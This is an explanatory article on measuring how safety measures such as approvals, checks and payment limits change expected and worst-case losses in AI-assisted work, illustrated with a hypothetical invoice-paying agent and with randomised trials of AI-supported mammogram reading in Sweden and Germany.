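# Measuring how much safety measures reduce expected and worst-case losses in AI-assisted work

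## What it means for a safety measure to reduce risk

Companies, hospitals and public bodies now use AI systems for some of their ordinary work, such as reading scans, writing software and paying bills. These systems make mistakes, and outsiders sometimes trick them, so organizations add safety measures. A person approves certain actions before they take effect, software checks others automatically, permissions limit what the system can reach, and backups make some of the damage reversible. Risk managers call any step that lowers the probability or size of a loss a mitigation.

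Measuring how much a mitigation helps means comparing the possible losses with and without it. In either case, a company may lose nothing next year, a little, or more than it can afford. A loss distribution gives the possible losses over a stated period and the probability of each. A mitigation changes this distribution, and it can make small, common losses less frequent without changing the probability or size of a rare, ruinous one.

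The tools for describing such distributions come largely from nuclear engineering and from finance. Quantitative risk analysis grew up around the nuclear power plants of the 1970s, which, as Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, recounts, were so new that engineers had to borrow reliability data from submarine reactors. Out of that work came a definition that engineers still teach. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set:

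R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it treats an unlikely catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products are the same. Instead, they drew a risk curve, which shows, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

Kaplan and Garrick also wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in a liner. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. The formula works as a slogan but is too coarse for measuring a mitigation, because it does not show whether the safeguard changed how often harm occurs or how bad it is.

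### Failure, harm and severity

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent, an AI model that can act through software tools, to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each emailed invoice, matches it to an order and prepares a payment. A clerk approves payments above a set amount, and the bank carries them out. Sometimes the agent fails by preparing a payment it should not, for example because it pays a bill twice, misreads an amount or copies bank details from a forged invoice. If the clerk notices the mistake, the company loses nothing. The failure causes harm only if the money is sent and not recovered, and the severity of the harm is the amount lost.

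Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, writes the expected loss along one such path as a product of three factors:

E(L) = P(F) × P(H | F) × E(S | F, H)

F is the failure, H is harm that follows from it after all the safeguards have acted, and S is the severity. The vertical bar means "given", and E stands for a probability-weighted average. R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) is a framework for deciding whether an organisation may put a particular AI system into service. Srivastava, a single independent researcher, proposed it and states that no part of it has been empirically validated. The formula does not need such validation because it follows from the ordinary rules of conditional probability, and Srivastava does not present it as new.

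For example, if the agent handles 50,000 invoices a year and fails on 1 in 100, it fails on 500 a year. The clerk misses one failure in five, and the average harmful payment costs $1,000. The expected loss is therefore 0.01 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $2 per invoice, or $100,000 a year.

Mitigations act on different factors. A better model or cleaner invoices lower P(F). Human approval and automatic checks don't change the failure rate, but they lower P(H | F), the chance that a failure gets through. A daily payment limit, or an agreement with the bank to recall payments within a day, lowers the severity. Permissions can affect several factors at once. An agent that cannot add new payees cannot make certain errors, and one that cannot pay more than $5,000 at a time can make only small ones. Measures that lower either probability are frequency-reducing, and measures that lower severity are severity-limiting.

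The factors do not always move independently, as an invented case from Srivastava shows. An agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures cause harm, and each harmful failure costs 60 units of money on average, so the expected loss is 1.92 per session. The operator then adds an independent check on the server that enforces a limit. The agent still fails in 4% of sessions, but only 1% of the failures now cause harm, and the expected loss drops to 0.028. The average harm rises from 60 to 70 because the harms that still get through are the larger ones. Anyone who tracked only the average harm per incident would wrongly conclude that the check had increased the risk.

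A monitor prevents harm only if it detects the failure, someone acts in time, and the action contains the damage. If these steps succeed with probabilities d, t and c, each given that the previous step succeeded, the share of failures stopped is d × t × c. For example, a monitor that detects 90% of failures, with an 80% chance of a timely response and an 80% chance that the response works, stops 58% of them. If nobody responds to alerts at night, t is zero for those hours and no failures are stopped, whatever the detection rate. Stopping 58% of failures reduces harm by 58% if the failures the monitor misses are as likely to do damage as those it catches. If it mostly catches harmless failures, the reduction is smaller.

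Multiplying the miss rates of two successive safeguards gives the probability that both miss only if their misses are independent. If an automatic check misses 10% of bad payments and a clerk misses 20%, for example, independence would mean that both miss 2%. But the check and the clerk may both rely on the supplier's name and address, which would be correct on a good forgery. Srivastava applies a bound from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Without evidence of independence, the probability that both miss can be anywhere from zero to the smaller of the two miss rates, here 10%. At 10%, the clerk catches none of the bad payments that the check misses.

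Harm can also occur without any failure by the agent. The agent may apply the company's payment rules correctly and leave a small supplier short of cash, or an employee may use it to pay an invoice that the employee made up. R-BED estimates harm from intended behaviour and harm from misuse separately. A measure that halves the agent's error rate does not fix a harmful payment rule, and people who misuse a system adapt to its safeguards, unlike errors such as misread digits.

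### From the average loss to the worst case

Suppose the invoice agent loses a steady $100,000 a year to routine errors and also has a 1% chance each year of losing a further $10 million, for example because an attacker takes over a large supplier's mailbox and the agent redirects several big payments. The total loss in a year, L, is then $100,000 with probability 99% and $10.1 million with probability 1%.

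The expected loss weights each possible total by its probability:

E(L) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … = 0.99 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $10,100,000 = $200,000

The $200,000 figure is what the company would pay per year on average over a very long run, though no actual year costs that amount. It is the right figure for someone who can wait that long. Paté-Cornell calls it insufficient for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives the extremes more weight than the average does. A company that a $10 million loss would bankrupt is in that position.

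Finance produced the next measure. Value at risk at a level α, such as 99%, is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least α:

VaR(α) = the smallest z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ α

The invoice agent's loss has exactly a 99% chance of staying within $100,000, so its value at risk at 99% is $100,000. Financial regulators widely adopted this measure. It has a serious defect, however, because it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond the threshold might be, as *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) explains. The agent's value at risk would be $100,000 whether the rare loss was $10 million or $10 billion.

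Expected shortfall repairs this by averaging over the bad outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define it so as to capture the average loss in the worst cases, for instance the worst 1%. One way to write it is as the average of value at risk over every level from α up to 1:

ES(α) = (1 / (1 − α)) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, had reached the same quantity from another direction, under the name conditional value at risk. They were looking for something that a computer could minimise over a whole portfolio, and their formula is

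CVaR(α) = the minimum over z of z + E(max(L − z, 0)) / (1 − α)

Here z is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average overshoot beyond it, divided by the share of worst cases. For the invoice agent, a threshold of $100,000 gives an average overshoot of 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000. Dividing that by 0.01 and adding back the threshold gives $10 million + $100,000, or $10.1 million. Acerbi and Tasche showed that expected shortfall and conditional value at risk are the same measure.

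The worst case is one of two further measures that don't use probabilities. It is the largest loss that the stated assumptions allow, here $10.1 million. It corresponds to the far end of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which they label the maximum possible damage. The worst case is only as reliable as the list of scenarios behind it. Because such a list may be incomplete, Kaplan and Garrick added a category for everything the analysts had not thought of and gave it its own probability.

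A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event in detail and estimates the resulting loss without assigning the event a probability. For the invoice agent, an attacker could control a supplier's mailbox for two days at the end of the quarter, while the usual clerk is on leave and the stand-in approves everything. The company would then estimate how much money would leave the account and whether it could survive the loss. R-BED requires at least one such scenario for any system with authority to act at scale. It reserves value at risk and expected shortfall for cases where someone can defend the loss distribution, and otherwise favors omitting the tail figure over inventing one.

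### Three measures with the same average effect

The company is considering three mitigations. Measure A is a duplicate-invoice check that halves the routine losses. Measure B is a telephone call to the supplier whenever bank details change, which halves the yearly chance of the large loss. Measure C is a payment limit at the bank that caps the large loss at $5 million. Leaving aside what each one costs, the results are these:

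| | Expected loss | Value at risk, 99% | Expected shortfall, 99% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | $200,000 | $100,000 | $10.1 million | $10.1 million |
| A: halve routine losses | $150,000 | $50,000 | $10.05 million | $10.05 million |
| B: halve the chance of the large loss | $150,000 | $100,000 | $5.1 million | $10.1 million |
| C: cap the large loss at $5 million | $150,000 | $100,000 | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |

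Each of the three measures saves an expected $50,000 a year, but they change the risk curve in different ways. The duplicate check shifts the entire curve $50,000 towards zero. The telephone call halves the probability of the large loss without changing its size, while the payment limit makes that loss smaller but no less likely.

If the company chose by value at risk at 99%, it would buy the duplicate check, because only that measure changes the figure. The telephone call and the payment limit appear to do nothing, although only they address the loss that could close the company. Expected shortfall reverses the ranking, because either of those two measures reduces it by about half, while the duplicate check reduces it by only half a percent.

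With B, the telephone call, the large loss has a probability of 0.5%, so the worst 1% of years is half large-loss years at $10.1 million and half ordinary years at $100,000. The average of these losses, the expected shortfall at 99%, is $5.1 million. It is the same with C, because every year in the worst 1% then costs $5.1 million. The two measures also have equal expected shortfall at any lower level, but above 99% it is higher with B. At 99.5%, every year in the worst 0.5% costs $10.1 million with B, the same as with no measure, while expected shortfall with C is still $5.1 million. B does not reduce the size of the large loss, so it does not help a company survive a year in which that loss occurs. A stress scenario that assumes the theft happens shows the same difference between B and C.

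Value at risk can also jump when the level is made slightly stricter if losses are concentrated at a few amounts, as Rockafellar and Uryasev describe in general terms in their 2002 paper. In the example, raising the level from 99% to 99.1% increases value at risk without any new measure from $100,000 to $10.1 million. With B, the telephone call, it stays at $100,000. B therefore seems to have no effect at 99% but to eliminate the problem at 99.1%. Expected shortfall with B rises only from $5.1 million to about $5.7 million.

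A common definition of expected shortfall also fails when losses take only a few distinct values. R-BED, like many texts, defines it as the average loss given that the loss is at least the value at risk. This is correct for smooth distributions. But the invoice agent's value at risk is $100,000, and it loses at least that much every year, so the formula averages over all years and returns $200,000, which is too low by a factor of fifty. The 2002 paper's definition handles this case by counting only as much of the probability at the threshold as is needed to make up the worst 1%. Any model built from a handful of scenarios has probability concentrated at single loss values, so anyone who computes a tail figure for an AI system should check which definition the spreadsheet uses.

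A more theoretical complaint against value at risk comes from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which sets out four properties that a sensible measure should have. In Acerbi and Tasche's statement of them, an activity that can never lose money has no positive risk; two activities together carry no more risk than the sum of their separate risks; scaling an activity scales its risk by the same factor; and adding a sure loss of a fixed amount raises the risk by that amount. Expected shortfall meets all four, but value at risk can fail the second. Suppose the company runs two invoice agents whose large losses are independent, each with a value at risk of $100,000 at 99%. The chance that neither has a large loss in the year is only 98%, so the pair's value at risk at 99% is $10.2 million, far more than the $200,000 sum of their separate values.

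How much this matters in practice is debatable. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, found that value at risk is well behaved in most practical applications and argued that coherence alone does not justify a more complicated measure. That may be true for market portfolios, but about the worst case for value at risk is a system with small steady losses and one rare, enormous loss whose probability is close to the chosen level. Many AI agents with access to money or data resemble such a system.

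The table also assumes that the payment limit is certain to hold, which no one would know. If the limit fails one time in ten when the company needs it, there is a 0.1% chance each year of losing $10.1 million and a 0.9% chance of losing $5.1 million. Expected loss hardly changes, at $155,000, and expected shortfall rises to $5.6 million, but the worst case returns to $10.1 million. So a worst-case claim depends entirely on whether the limit can fail at all, and a limit that the agent's own software enforces deserves less trust than one that the bank enforces.

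The 1% is also uncertain. Kaplan and Garrick held that a full statement of risk takes a family of curves rather than one, because the probabilities are uncertain. If the true yearly chance could be anything from 0.5% to 2%, then B and C each save between $25,000 and $100,000 a year in expectation. A saves $50,000 a year across that range, and a year or so of accounts will be enough to confirm it.

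### Per invoice, per person, per year

A probability of harm means little unless we know what period or activity it covers. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, explains that if the probability is per year and the damage is in euros, the risk is in euros per year. Paté-Cornell likewise computes probabilities either per unit of time or per operation. The choice matters for AI systems because one system may act millions of times.

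The level of risk can depend heavily on which event the probability refers to, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it imposes heavier duties where risk is higher. The probability that a given interaction causes harm is usually tiny, but the probability that some interaction causes harm this year adds up over all users and all days of use, and it can be close to one. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health very slightly but the accumulated effect may be serious. They compare the ambiguity to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that four such days in ten see some rain or that it will rain for 40% of the day.

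If each of n independent actions has probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% chance per action becomes 63% over 100 actions. For the invoice agent, a 1% yearly chance of the large loss over 50,000 invoices is equivalent to about one in five million per invoice, which is too low to measure in any test run before launch. Both figures describe the same agent, but a vendor would probably quote the per-invoice figure and a worried finance director the yearly one.

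Greater exposure can also offset a mitigation's benefit. Suppose the agent works well and the company doubles its volume, which raises routine losses to $200,000 and the yearly chance of the large loss to about 2%. The company then adds measure B, the telephone calls, which halves the chance of the large loss per invoice and so returns the yearly chance to about 1%. Expected shortfall at 99% stays at $10.2 million, because large-loss years fill the worst 1% with or without the calls. In the same circumstances, the payment limit would still reduce it to $5.2 million.

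It also matters whose losses are measured, because an average over all suppliers may hide the fact that most of the misdirected money belonged to two of them. R-BED requires several quantities to be reported separately: everything the business activity puts at risk, the part that the AI system influences, the decisions a failure affected, the decisions that led to harm, and the incremental loss. Incremental loss is the loss with the system minus the loss under a stated alternative, and it can be negative. If clerks lost $150,000 a year by paying wrong invoices before the agent was introduced, the agent's $100,000 of routine losses is an improvement of $50,000. But if no clerk would have fallen for the mailbox attack, the entire loss from that attack is incremental.

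Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies assessing their own systems will choose whichever interpretation puts them in a lower risk class, a practice they call risk hacking. Another form of it is treating "never observed" as "probability zero", which gives a provider a reason to collect little data. They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations side by side. They also describe a blind spot of expected risk, where harm is extreme but so improbable that multiplying the two gives a small number, and they interpret the Act as putting severity before probability. A modest equivalent for a company choosing safeguards is to state the loss per action and per year, and to give a tail figure or a stress scenario next to the average.

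### How to estimate the effect of a measure

The discussion so far has treated the effects of safety measures as known. In practice, someone has to estimate them, for example by working out that a telephone call halves the chance of a theft. Estimation methods differ mainly in the assumptions that must hold for the estimate to be right.

A randomised comparison requires the fewest assumptions. The company randomly assigns invoices to a process with the duplicate check or to one without it, and compares the losses. Randomisation evens out the other differences between the two groups, known and unknown. The company must still assume that one group does not affect the other, that the invoices and staff in the trial resemble future ones, and that enough harmful events occur to compare. Routine errors are frequent enough. With 25,000 invoices in each group, the company would expect about 50 harmful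 payments without the check and 25 with it, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The $10 million loss is far too rare to study with this kind of trial.

Where harm is rare or too serious to allow, engineers can run the same test with the measure on and with it off. They deliberately feed the system failures, such as forged invoices in a copy of the payment system, and count how many get through. This estimates P(H | F) directly, assuming that the two runs differ only in the measure and that the staged failures resemble real ones. Clumsy forgeries, for example, will make any check look more effective than it is. Paté-Cornell makes the more general point that test data are more useful the closer the tested part and its surroundings are to the actual ones.

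R-BED includes a cautious way to read such a test. In Srivastava's hypothetical numbers, 12 of 40 failures cause harm with the control off and 1 of 80 with it on. The raw rates are 30% and 1.25%, so the control appears to remove 96% of the harm. But a single event in 80 trials is thin evidence. The method therefore takes the upper confidence bound for the rate with the control, about 6.8%, and divides it by the lower bound for the rate without it, about 16.6%. The result is 0.41. On this reading the company may claim that the control removes at least 59% of the harm, and the distance between 59% and 96% is the price of the small sample. (A test with no failures at all likewise yields only an upper bound on the rate.)

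The 0.41 figure is conservative only in how it allows for chance. It does not account for unrealistic test cases or for attackers who change their methods once the control is in place, and it does not measure the size of the harms that still get through. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, one of which is that ratios of this kind predict how well a control later performs in real operation.

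Before-and-after comparison is cheaper and far more common. The company compares its losses before and after introducing the check, and must assume that nothing else changed, such as the volume of invoices, the model behind the agent, the staff or the attackers. For AI systems that is a strong assumption, since a supplier may replace the model several times a year. Companies also tend to introduce safeguards after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better with or without a safeguard. The underlying rate of incidents may also change over time. Paté-Cornell cites Japanese records going back to the year 840 in which very large earthquakes appear to become more frequent, so an analyst who assumes a constant rate gets a different answer from one who does not.

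A before-and-after comparison fails for the rare loss because the loss seldom happens even without the measure. At a 1% yearly chance, the company has a 90% probability of passing ten years without the large loss. If measure B, the telephone calls, halves the chance, the probability rises to 95%. Ten years without the loss are almost as likely without the calls as with them, so they are very weak evidence of whether the calls work. Paté-Cornell describes how, before the 2010 accident, the crew of the BP well in the Gulf of Mexico hoped that because no catastrophe had happened yet, none would happen on their watch. There had already been several near misses, which were better evidence of the risk.

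That leaves expert judgement, which Paté-Cornell describes as both essential and controversial. Experts may have an interest in the answer, and some are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. She would consult several experts, mainly on the parts of a problem where they have real experience. This is a good argument for splitting a risk into factors before estimating it. A security specialist may well have a basis for estimating how often attackers take over supplier mailboxes, even though nobody has much basis for estimating the yearly chance of losing $10 million through an invoice agent. Staged forgeries can show how often the agent and the clerk accept changed bank details, and the bank's payment limit caps how much money can leave in a day. Each factor then has the best evidence available for it, though the product is no more reliable than the least reliable factor. Srivastava would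 reserve the word "causal" for results from designed experiments and label all other results by the kind of evidence behind them. For R-BED, a designed experiment means random assignment, a control group running at the same time or deliberate injection of failures.

When the factors are ranges rather than single values, the order of the arithmetic affects the estimated saving. Srivastava takes an invented system with 100,000 sessions and an expected loss of between 1,000 and 12,000 units of money, and a monitoring policy that stops between 25% and 58% of the harm. If an analyst calculates the range of losses with and without the policy and subtracts one from the other, the saving is between minus 7,976 and plus 11,576, so the policy might seem to do damage. This is misleading because both ranges depend on the same unknown failure rate, which cannot be high in one and low in the other. Multiplying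 the baseline loss by the share of harm stopped counts that uncertainty only once and gives a saving of between 252 and 6,912. The policy therefore reduces the expected loss in every case, though the size of the reduction is uncertain by a factor of 27.

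## Mammogram reading with AI, measured in randomised trials

Breast cancer screening is one of the few kinds of AI-assisted work where investigators have randomly assigned people to a process with or without AI and then counted the harm that followed. Programmes screen so many women that even a harm affecting fewer than two in a thousand produces enough cases to compare. The AI is also an unusual safety measure because hospitals want it partly to replace a safeguard they already have.

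European screening programmes use a second reader as a safeguard. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and they can send a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. This is a small gain for twice the reading, and breast radiologists are scarce in many countries.

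Lång's team designed the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial to test a different division of labour at four Swedish screening sites. A commercial program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and each score is meant to cover about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist reads examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious areas, but radiologists switch on the marks only after looking at the images unaided. Radiologists are instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

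The trial measures the combined effect of removing the second reader from more than nine in ten examinations and adding a score and marks, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. The interim data show why the second reader is seldom needed. Among 30,464 examinations scoring 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one per 5,000 readings. The 490 examinations in the top 1% of risk contained 136 of the AI group's 244 cancers.

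### Design and results

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. It assigned them after the images were taken, so neither the women nor the staff operating the machines knew who was in which group. The 16 radiologists did know. They all read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read.

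*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the main outcome after two years of follow-up, the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

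| | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

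Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The evidence for these results is strong. It is weaker for interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), which matter more because they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

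Better reading could not prevent all interval cancers, since some tumours only become visible after the screening. In the retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. That would be roughly 19 to 28 of the 93 in the double-reading group, so preventing 11 would be a considerable achievement if the difference is real.

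### What the 20% margin accepts

MASAI is a non-inferiority trial. It tests whether the new method is at most a stated amount worse than the old one, whereas an ordinary trial tests whether it is better. This design suits a method that has some other advantage, in this case less reading work. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so the investigators must choose in advance how much extra harm they would accept. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the extra harm lies below this limit, called the non-inferiority margin.

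Lång and colleagues set the non-inferiority margin at a 20% increase in interval cancers, weighing the number of these cancers against the reading workload. The rate under double reading was 1.76 per 1,000 women, so a 20% increase would mean about 350 more interval cancers per million women screened. The investigators did not expect that many, but they committed to calling the method non-inferior if the data ruled out anything worse. A large enough trial would therefore pass a method that truly caused 15% more interval cancers. Someone who thinks halving the reading does not justify 350 more interval cancers should reject the margin, whatever the trial's result.

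The trial passed narrowly, with an upper limit of 1.18 against a threshold of 1.20. A standard log-normal approximation reproduces the published interval from the counts. It gives an upper limit of 1.21 if the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82. The trial would then have failed, although the best estimate would still have been a 10% reduction. For the programme of a million women, the published interval ranges from about 620 fewer interval cancers to about 320 more.

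An interim safety check allowed the investigators to halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. After 80,033 women, the AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

### Large and aggressive cancers

A count of all interval cancers mixes mild outcomes with severe ones, so Gommers and colleagues also counted invasive cancers, which can spread; cancers classed as T2 or above, which are mostly larger than 20 mm; and cancers of any molecular subtype except luminal A, which has the best prognosis. The confidence intervals below come from applying the log-normal approximation to their counts.

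| Interval cancers | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) |
| Large (T2 or above) | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52–1.21) |
| Aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49–1.08) |

All three differences favour the AI, and by more than the overall 12%. They are not independent evidence, because one tumour can be invasive, large and aggressive at once. The numbers are also small enough that moving five of the 86 women with large interval cancers to the other group would remove the difference. For large cancers, the upper limit of 1.21 is just outside the 20% margin, so the trial's data show non-inferiority for interval cancers overall but would not show it for large ones alone. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, which seems right.

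Screening found 44 large cancers in the AI group and 48 in the double-reading group. Including interval cancers, 82 women in the AI group and 96 in the double-reading group had a tumour that was already large when it was found. This difference again favours AI, but it could again be due to chance. Nobody has yet shown an effect on deaths.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison from January 2026, gives some reason for caution about the severe cases. The newer version of an AI model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. An upgrade can thus improve average performance without improving results for the cancers that screening misses.

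Randomising individual women also cannot reveal the damage from a fault that affects all of them at once. Software failures left 342 examinations in MASAI's AI group without a score, and these went to two readers. A fault that gave falsely low scores to a whole site's mammograms would be harder to notice, and only one reader would check the mammograms of many women with cancer. Lång and colleagues say any programme adopting such a system needs to monitor the algorithm's performance.

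### The German safety net

The PRAIM study tested a different use of AI in Germany's screening programme, one that kept both human readers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, made by the German company Vara, tags clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. It also has what the company calls a safety net, which shows an alert if a radiologist judges an examination normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must reconsider.

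Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for an alert. The radiologist had seen nothing suspicious in 2,233 of these and so received the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48%. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, and 337 recalls found no cancer. Nobody yet knows how many women had cancer among the 1,156 whose alerts radiologists rejected.

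Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most of them, but the claim assumes that the other radiologist would have missed them too, and that the first radiologist would not have looked more carefully without an alert to rely on.

PRAIM has a weaker comparison group than MASAI for estimating the effect on the whole programme. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom. This moved suspicious examinations into the control group and made the original analysis plan unusable.

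The investigators replaced it with a weighting method. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag, and gave most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. Before this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had 16% more recalls. After it, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the AI group had 2.5% fewer recalls.

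This estimate is right only if the weights capture every reason for the choice of viewer that is also related to cancer. The tag has two values, normal or not, so some bias would remain if radiologists moved the most worrying untagged examinations to their usual software. The investigators ran a placebo analysis, in which the effect should be zero, and got 0.8%. The confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could not exclude a bias more than half the size of the estimated effect. MASAI does not depend on this assumption about the weights, because it decided at random how each mammogram would be read.

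The 204 cancers found through the alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. This is close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 and gives it some independent support.

### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause any problems. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment with no benefit. This harm is hard to measure because the biopsy confirms a cancer, so each case looks like a success, and no one can tell afterwards that the cancer was harmless. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, especially low-grade ones.

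In PRAIM, the AI group had 0.6 more in situ cancers per 1,000 women, which is more than half of the total increase. Eisemann and colleagues accept that this raises the question of overdiagnosis. MASAI's results are more reassuring. Only 23 of its 76 additional cancers were in situ, and each group had three low-grade cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, the usual type of in situ cancer. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the AI mainly led to earlier diagnosis of cancers that matter. A position paper from July 2026, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also interprets the additional cancers as a sign of clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

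The two-year results leave more room for doubt. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, but the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 must be some mixture of chance, tumours that the next screening would have caught anyway, and tumours that would never have caused harm. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

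The next screening round can help settle this. If the AI only found cancers sooner, the women in its group should have correspondingly fewer in that round, provided both groups' mammograms are then read the same way.

Any overdiagnosis also inflates one of the trial's headline figures. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, so the miss rate fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%. But the number of missed cancers fell by only 12%. The rest of the drop in the miss rate came from screening finding more cancers, including any overdiagnosed ones.

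### Radiologists' reliance on the AI

A radiologist who trusts the AI's score may look less closely, a problem that affects human review of AI output in general. MASAI's designers chose to make use of the score's influence on radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. This shows that they used their own judgement about high scores, but the dangerous error is trusting a low score that is wrong. Interval cancers are a better test of that, and they did not increase. However, that result covers less than two years of use by radiologists who were new to the system, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow with time.

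PRAIM offers weak evidence that showing radiologists a "normal" tag leads them to miss cancers. Radiologists in the AI group, who saw the tag, found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations. Those in the control group, who did not see it, found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. But the counts are small, the groups were not randomised, and both groups sent tagged examinations to a consensus conference about equally often. Even if reliance on the tag explains the whole difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, compared with 204 found after alerts.

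### Other systems and other countries

MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre read all the mammograms. The trial recalled about 2% of women, compared with about 4% in PRAIM. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), but said these factors may limit how far the results apply elsewhere. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

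PRAIM partly answers this objection, because it covered 119 radiologists, five makes of machine and a different AI system, and also found more cancers. However, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found no overall difference in detection (ratio 1.01, 0.96 to 1.07). Some of those studies were retrospective, and a retrospective study can easily undercount the extra cancers AI detects, because a woman flagged only by the software was not recalled and her cancer may not be on record.

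Accuracy also varies between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, pooled results for AI reading alone. On average, the software scored a mammogram with cancer higher than one without about 89% of the time, but the expected range for a new setting was 73% to 96%. The review concludes that a programme cannot rely on the average without testing the system locally.

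The drawbacks of AI reading can change with the design. In Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues let software clear low-risk examinations with no human reading, as Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, this strategy reduced workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the strategy failed its non-inferiority test on that outcome.

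More recalls can also use up the time AI saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* estimates that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would take more time than replacing one of the two readers saves. MASAI counted readings, not hours, and its investigators have not yet published their cost-effectiveness analysis.

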